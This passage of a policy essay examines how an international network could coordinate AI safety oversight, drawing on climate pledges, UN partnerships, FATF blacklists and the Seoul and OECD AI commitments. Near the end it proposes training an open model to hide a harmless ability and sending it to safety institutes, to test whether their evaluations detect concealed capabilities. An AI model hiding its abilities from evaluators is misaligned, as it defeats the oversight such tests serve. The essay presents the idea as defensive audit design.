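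A developing country works with one of these agencies to design a project, and the Facility decides whether to pay for it. The agency supervises the work for a fee. At 9.5%, the fee for managing a $5 million grant would be $475,000. New agencies have to meet standards for financial management and for protecting people and the environment.

In a chapter of *International Organizations as Orchestrators*, Graham and Thompson found that the Facility had money for its work on adapting to climate change but lacked the means to carry out projects, so it relied on agencies with staff and experience in developing countries. Member governments had wanted to use those agencies instead of building another large bureaucracy. This explains why governments chose orchestration, but it does not show that the resulting projects were better than ones the Facility ran itself would have been.

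The Facility's money gives it more control than an ordinary orchestrator has. It can reject a World Bank proposal or stop sending new funds, though it cannot give the Bank orders. An AI fund could use similar leverage while leaving the work to capable institutes and universities. For example, Singapore's institute could manage a grant that paid for Kenya to buy computing time and run its own fraud tests.

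The arrangement could also leave control with the intermediary. Developing countries complained that climate money reached them slowly and through international agencies. The Adaptation Fund, a separate climate fund, responded by letting approved national bodies manage grants directly. A Senegalese organisation became the first to qualify, in 2010. An AI fund could likewise start with experienced agencies and move to direct grants once a recipient had shown it could manage the money and protect sensitive tests.

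### Support and dependence

Critics could object that this support would make weaker institutes dependent on their funders. A government-run fund would reduce the pressure to please companies but could create similar pressure to please the largest donors.

Having several sources of support helps only if they can replace each other. IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources. Suppose each source in such a project has an independent 80% chance of renewal. If the project needs all five, it has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of continuing unchanged, compared with more than 99.9% if any one would be enough. A project that gets data from one donor, computing power from another and model access from a third may therefore be less secure than one with a single reliable donor.

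Trained staff, open software and a downloaded model reduce dependence on donors because they remain useful after a grant ends, unlike cloud credits. Donors can also reduce it by promising several years of funding, letting recipients publish without approval, and giving notice before ending support. Money alone would not be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

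Institutes would need a coordinator less as they grew stronger, so the coordinator might be tempted to keep them cooperative with small grants renewed every year. Institutes funded this way would have little chance to build lasting facilities. Long grants with a few conditions fixed at the start, such as keeping full logs and reporting every test, would give them a better chance of becoming capable but leave the coordinator with less influence later.

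## Public commitments, peer review and reputation

A coordinator that has little money to offer can still use publicity. It can invite governments or companies to make public promises, and then check whether they kept them. Customers, investors and other governments may then favour those that did, which gives the rest a reason to improve.

This method most often fails at checking whether promises are kept. Collecting promises is easy, but checking them takes staff and access and may embarrass the participants whose goodwill the organiser needs. Without checks, outsiders can react only to the promise, so a company gets credit as soon as it signs.

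### Climate promises

International climate summits provide a large body of evidence on public commitments. In *Global Climate Action 2022*, Kuramochi, Chan and colleagues (2022) counted 601 cooperative initiatives launched since 2013, in which businesses, cities and governments promised to cut emissions or prepare for a warmer climate. About 60% had produced no relevant output.

The researchers measured output by listing what each initiative was meant to do and looking for products that matched. An initiative that aims to cut emissions through training and campaigning, for example, should hold training events and publish campaign material. This standard is easy to meet, because the events count even if nobody who attended them changed anything.

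A 2022 study by Chan, Hale and others applied the same measure to initiatives launched over five years of summits. Kuramochi and colleagues cite its finding that initiatives from later summits performed worse on average. This may be because the organisers started with the easiest tasks, and the pandemic stopped many events. New emissions initiatives were also less likely to have monitoring arrangements (25% of those launched in 2021, compared with 51% of older ones), although some may have added them later.

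In a more recent review, *Ten Years of Paris Agreement*, Manimaran, Prasad and Sharma (2025) studied 203 initiatives that involved national governments. About 5% had achieved their goals and another 39% published regular updates, while just over a fifth had stalled or gone silent after the first announcement. The review counts regular updates as a sign of progress, whereas Kuramochi and colleagues looked for products that matched an initiative's purpose, so its more favourable results are not directly comparable with theirs.

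About 53% of the 203 initiatives had no clear target, so nobody could have judged whether they succeeded. Only 28% had a budget. Those with targets, staff and money made more progress, but this does not prove that a budget would help the others, because organisers who intend to deliver are probably more likely to ask for one.

### The UN's sustainability partnerships

The UN had a similar experience after its 2002 summit on sustainable development in Johannesburg, where it promoted voluntary partnerships between governments, businesses and charities. More than 340 eventually registered. Pattberg, Biermann and colleagues (2012) built a database of them and added detailed case studies in *Public–Private Partnerships for Sustainable Development*.

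*Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Pattberg and Widerberg, 2015) reports that about 38% of the partnerships had little or no measurable output more than five years after they began. Of those that did produce something, 42% were doing work with no direct connection to their stated goals. Altogether, 211 of the 340 partnerships (62%) were inactive, had no output or were working on something else.

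Few partnerships had the means to do more. About 30% seemed to have staff, 23% had office space and 15% had a budget plan. Registration required none of these, so a partnership with no staff, office or budget could appear on the same UN list as a serious one. Voluntary partnerships can still succeed. Pattberg and Widerberg consider the GAVI Alliance, which expands access to vaccines, highly effective.

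### Output, effect and self-selection

Even the productive initiatives may not have reduced emissions. Similarly, an AI company can publish a safety plan (an output) without changing how it releases its models (a change in behaviour), and a change in behaviour may not prevent any harm (the effect). Researchers often measure outputs because they can find them on a website. To measure effects, they must estimate what would have happened without the promise.

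It is difficult to tell whether a public commitment changes behavior, because participants choose whether to join. For example, if six of ten companies already test their models carefully, they may be the only ones to sign a promise to do so. If those six still test carefully a year later and the other four still don't, the promise will appear to have worked even though it changed nothing.

Climate initiatives show that public commitments can do little to recruit more countries. Kuramochi and colleagues examined 12 initiatives that governments launched around the 2021 Glasgow summit, on subjects such as coal power and methane. If every country joined and kept its word, global emissions in 2030 would be nearly 11 billion tonnes lower than under existing national plans. With only the current signatories, the reduction would be about 5 billion tonnes, partly because many of them had already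 planned to act. Membership barely changed in the following year, although the initiatives were supposed to put pressure on countries that had not signed.

Checking can also discourage ambition. Kuramochi and colleagues note that participants may be more likely to meet their targets when they set easy ones. A coordinator that published only the share of promises kept would reward companies for promising very little.

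### Peer review and blacklists in finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has much stronger checks. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its 40 Recommendations now also cover terrorist financing. About 180 countries have accepted the Recommendations, although they are not a treaty.

The FATF checks countries through mutual evaluations, in which outside experts study a country's laws, visit its officials and write a report. The government can comment on a draft before the members discuss and publish the final version. A full evaluation happens only about once a decade, but according to Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), follow-up reviews take place over the three years after it. A country with serious failings can end up on a public "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a blacklist.

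*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) argues that these lists work because banks move money away from listed countries, which makes it expensive for those countries to ignore the FATF. Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. *The Bankers' Blacklist*, also by Morse, adds that as foreign banks pull back, the listed country's own banks lobby their government for new laws.

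The evidence that banks penalise listed countries is disputed. In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) question whether markets punish these countries at all. Morse's estimate implies that listing reduced cross-border bank liabilities by about 14%, but missing data limited it to ten listed countries. With 47 listed countries in the sample, the estimated fall is about 2% and is not statistically significant. Banks also have dozens of other lists to consult, and they can buy detailed information on individual customers from specialist companies.

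Governments may still pass laws because they believe a listing will hurt them. A list can influence countries this way for years, but it would lose much of its force if governments learned that banks were ignoring it.

### Letters to firms that sell shell companies

A country can also pass a law without changing what businesses do. A shell company has no real business of its own, and criminals can use one to hide money if nobody knows who owns it. FATF rules therefore require firms that set up companies to identify their customers.

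Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to test whether firms followed the rule, an experiment summarised by Zimmerman in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. The researchers used 21 invented names to send 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries, asking for a company that would keep the owner's identity confidential. They randomly assigned different versions of the email to measure the effect of mentioning a particular rule or authority.

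Of all the replies, 48% failed to ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. A firm that followed the rule asked for certified photo identification. The table gives results for some of the letters, as a share of all requests, and omits partly compliant replies and refusals.

| Letter | Followed the rule | Broke the rule | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms outside the United States** | | | |
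| No rule mentioned | 18.9% | 8.7% | 44.9% |
| FATF rule | 16.9% | 9.0% | 48.6% |
| FATF rule and possible legal penalties | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| **American firms** | | | |
| No rule mentioned | 0.4% | 11.1% | 72.6% |
| FATF rule | 0.4% | 9.8% | 76.0% |
| Enforcement by the US tax authority | 0.4% | 7.6% | 79.9% |

Mentioning the FATF made no significant difference. The email about penalties may even have backfired. An earlier analysis of 1,264 firms in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) found that it significantly reduced both replies and compliance. Perhaps careful firms saw a customer who mentioned penalties as trouble and ignored the email.

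Mentioning the tax authority had more effect. Emails that did so reduced the share of American firms that broke the rule from 11.1% to 7.6%, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. More firms stayed silent, while the share that followed the rule did not change. Zimmerman nevertheless calls this an increase in compliance. A criminal would have needed about 13 emails on average to find a willing firm, instead of nine, which is a small obstacle.

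Abbott and colleagues included the experiment in their book as a test of orchestration, because the FATF depends on private firms to apply its rules. The result suggests that these firms care more about an authority that can punish them than about an international standard. It does not prove that the FATF has no influence over them, since one sentence in a stranger's email is a weaker reminder than an inspection.

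### Good laws and poor practice

The experiment also gave researchers a way to check the FATF's reviews. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared countries' grades on three recommendations with the behaviour of 1,639 firms. Two of the grades did not significantly predict whether firms followed the rules. The third did, but it explained less than 4% of the variation. Those reviews looked mainly at laws, so a government could improve its grade without inspecting any firms. The FATF has since given more weight to whether the laws work.

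The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, by which time many countries had tightened their rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports preliminary results that show no improvement in firms' behaviour and possibly a decline. FATF officials have complained about businesses that fill in forms without looking for real risks. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said of anti-money-laundering efforts that "everyone is doing badly".

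Pressure did seem to work in one group of countries, small offshore tax havens. Wealthy governments had spent years pushing them to tighten their laws, and firms there followed the rules much more often than firms in wealthy countries. Those firms were also more responsive to letters that mentioned international rules. Havens depend on foreign banks and customers, so they have more to lose from a bad reputation.

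The largest economies have less to fear from being listed. GI ACE's *Fighting illicit financial flows* (2026) concludes that the most important gaps are now in the United States and China, and that they undermine the whole system. Most leading AI developers are in the same two countries, so a list of irresponsible AI powers would probably have the least effect on the countries that matter most for AI safety.

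### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the best-known joint promise by AI companies. Four more joined later. The signatories include companies from the United States, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company assessed severe risks and what level of risk it considered intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. This promise was more precise than many of the climate pledges because it specified a document and a deadline. But each company set its own limits, and the commitments did not provide for anyone to check the results.

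In March 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. Eight of the 20 signatories had none. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments could have prompted at most nine of the 12, and some of those nine companies might have written a framework anyway.

A company can also weaken its framework after publishing it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to announce any such change. The revision is understandable in a competitive market, but it makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on those of its least careful competitor.

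Outsiders have tried to hold signatories to their commitments. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. The dispute was partly about whether an experimental version counted as a release, and no body had the authority to settle it.

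### The OECD's reporting framework

The G7 began its Hiroshima process on AI under Japan's presidency in 2023 and published a voluntary code of conduct for developers that October. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for organisations to report how they apply the code. Its questionnaire has seven sections, on subjects such as risk assessment, security, incident management and ways to identify AI-generated content.

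Twenty organisations reported in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies, and some small firms that do not build advanced models. Meta and xAI did not take part. Companies write their own answers and the OECD does not audit them.

The reports are still useful. A government can compare how two companies describe their tests, and a small developer can copy a larger one's procedures. But many answers are in prose, which makes them hard to compare or disprove. A company that writes "we conduct rigorous testing" tells readers less than one that reports 40 days of testing by six outside specialists. Requiring a few numbers would help, such as how many days outside evaluators had with each model before its release.

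By December 2026, voluntary reporting was only one of several ways to learn what developers do.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What the public can see | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Safety frameworks | No appointed body |
| OECD framework, 2025 | 20 organisations in the first round | Answers to a questionnaire | No auditor |
| California law, in force from January 2026 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Safety frameworks, and reports on new models | The state's attorney general, who can seek fines |
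| Embedded assessments, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators' reports, after redactions | Independent evaluators with inside access |

The California law turned the central promise made in Seoul into a legal duty for the largest developers. It also prohibits them from making seriously misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The voluntary promise may have made this easier by giving legislators an existing practice to write into law. Companies the law doesn't cover, including smaller developers, can still ignore their frameworks without being fined.

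Embedded evaluators could provide the checks that the Seoul commitments lack, because they can compare a company's framework with what its staff do. So far only two developers have agreed to host them, and both already had relatively detailed frameworks. The companies with the weakest procedures have the least reason to admit evaluators, and the same self-selection makes climate pledges hard to judge.

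The Paris Declaration of November 2026 added promises to disclose risks but no procedure for checking them. The Network could fill part of this gap by publishing a table of each promise, its deadline and the evidence that the company had kept it. This would need no special access, and a small secretariat could do most of the work.

### A peer review of safety institutes

Someone should review the institutes that judge companies. The Network has published a guide to good practice but does not check whether its members follow it. The FATF's experience suggests that reviewers should spend most of their time on an institute's work, because they can learn little from a well-written manual about how staff test models.

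| Question | Evidence for reviewers |
|---|---|
| Does the institute follow the methods it has endorsed? | Plans and logs from finished evaluations, chosen at random |
| Does it try hard enough to bring out a model's abilities? | A few tasks that reviewers rerun with their own prompts |
| Can it publish bad news? | Early drafts, and any changes that ministers or developers requested |
| Does it treat domestic and foreign developers alike? | A full list of models tested, with the time and tokens spent on each |
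| Do its findings lead to changes? | Developers' replies, and later tests of the same weakness |

The reviewers should choose the evaluations themselves, since an institute would naturally offer its best work. They would not need many. If one in five of an institute's evaluations had a serious fault, a random sample of five would include at least one of these 67% of the time, and a sample of ten 89% of the time.

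A tougher test would copy the shell-company experiment. The coordinator could take an open model, train it to hide an ability, and send it to every institute for a routine evaluation. An institute that missed the ability would learn of a weakness in its methods. The institutes would have to agree to such tests in advance, but would not need to know which model had been altered. The hidden ability should be harmless, such as speaking an invented language, so that a leak would do no damage.

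A ten-year cycle like the FATF's would be too slow for AI, where a test can go out of date within months. Reviewing each of the ten members every two years would mean five reviews a year. If each review took four people three weeks, the total would be 60 person-weeks a year, which is less than two full-time jobs. The host institute would also need time to prepare, which would be a burden for the smallest members. A shorter review could suit an institute that runs few tests of its own.

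As in peer assessment of laboratories, reviewers may be lenient towards people who will later review them. The Network could reduce this risk by including a statistician or an independent evaluator in every team. It could also publish the full report, except for sensitive details, with the institute's reply. A single grade would attract more attention, but it would give institutes a reason to focus on whatever raised it.

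Some governments would refuse to take part. The American institute has orders to guard against foreign regulation, so it is unlikely to let foreign officials examine its classified work. Britain could volunteer to be reviewed first. It coordinates the Network and is its most experienced tester, so it would have little to fear from a fair review, and a critical report on Britain would make it easier for smaller members to accept critical reports of their own.

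### Sanctions without law

A bad review would probably matter most to institutes that want something from the others. For example, an institute that hoped to receive sensitive test results could be refused them if reviewers found that it stored files carelessly. Its government would then have a practical reason to pay for better security. The threat would mean little to the United States, which has more information to give than to gain, so excluding it would hurt the other members more.

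Penalties can also harm the people who impose them. If the Network stopped sharing warnings with a member that did poor testing, that country's hospitals and banks would be less safe. It would be better to withhold privileges, such as leading a joint exercise or having others rely on that member's results, and keep sending urgent warnings to everyone.

For companies, the coordinator would need an outsider to do what banks do in Morse's account. Insurers are one possibility. An insurer that covers losses from AI systems would have to pay if a badly tested model caused damage, so it could charge more when a developer had refused outside testing. Large corporate customers might also ask for an independent report before signing a contract. Either could act without a new law, but only if the coordinator told them something they did not already know. Banks seem to make little use of FATF lists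 partly because they can buy more detailed information elsewhere.

A list of facts about each model would therefore be more useful than a list of good and bad companies. For every major release, it could show which institutes tested the model beforehand, how long they had to test it, and whether the developer fixed the problems they found. An insurer could look up the exact model a customer planned to use, and a developer could improve its record with the next release.

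The list should also give the reason for any missing test. In September 2026, for example, it could have included the White House's request to delay British testing. If a developer is following its government's wishes, blaming only the developer misdirects pressure.
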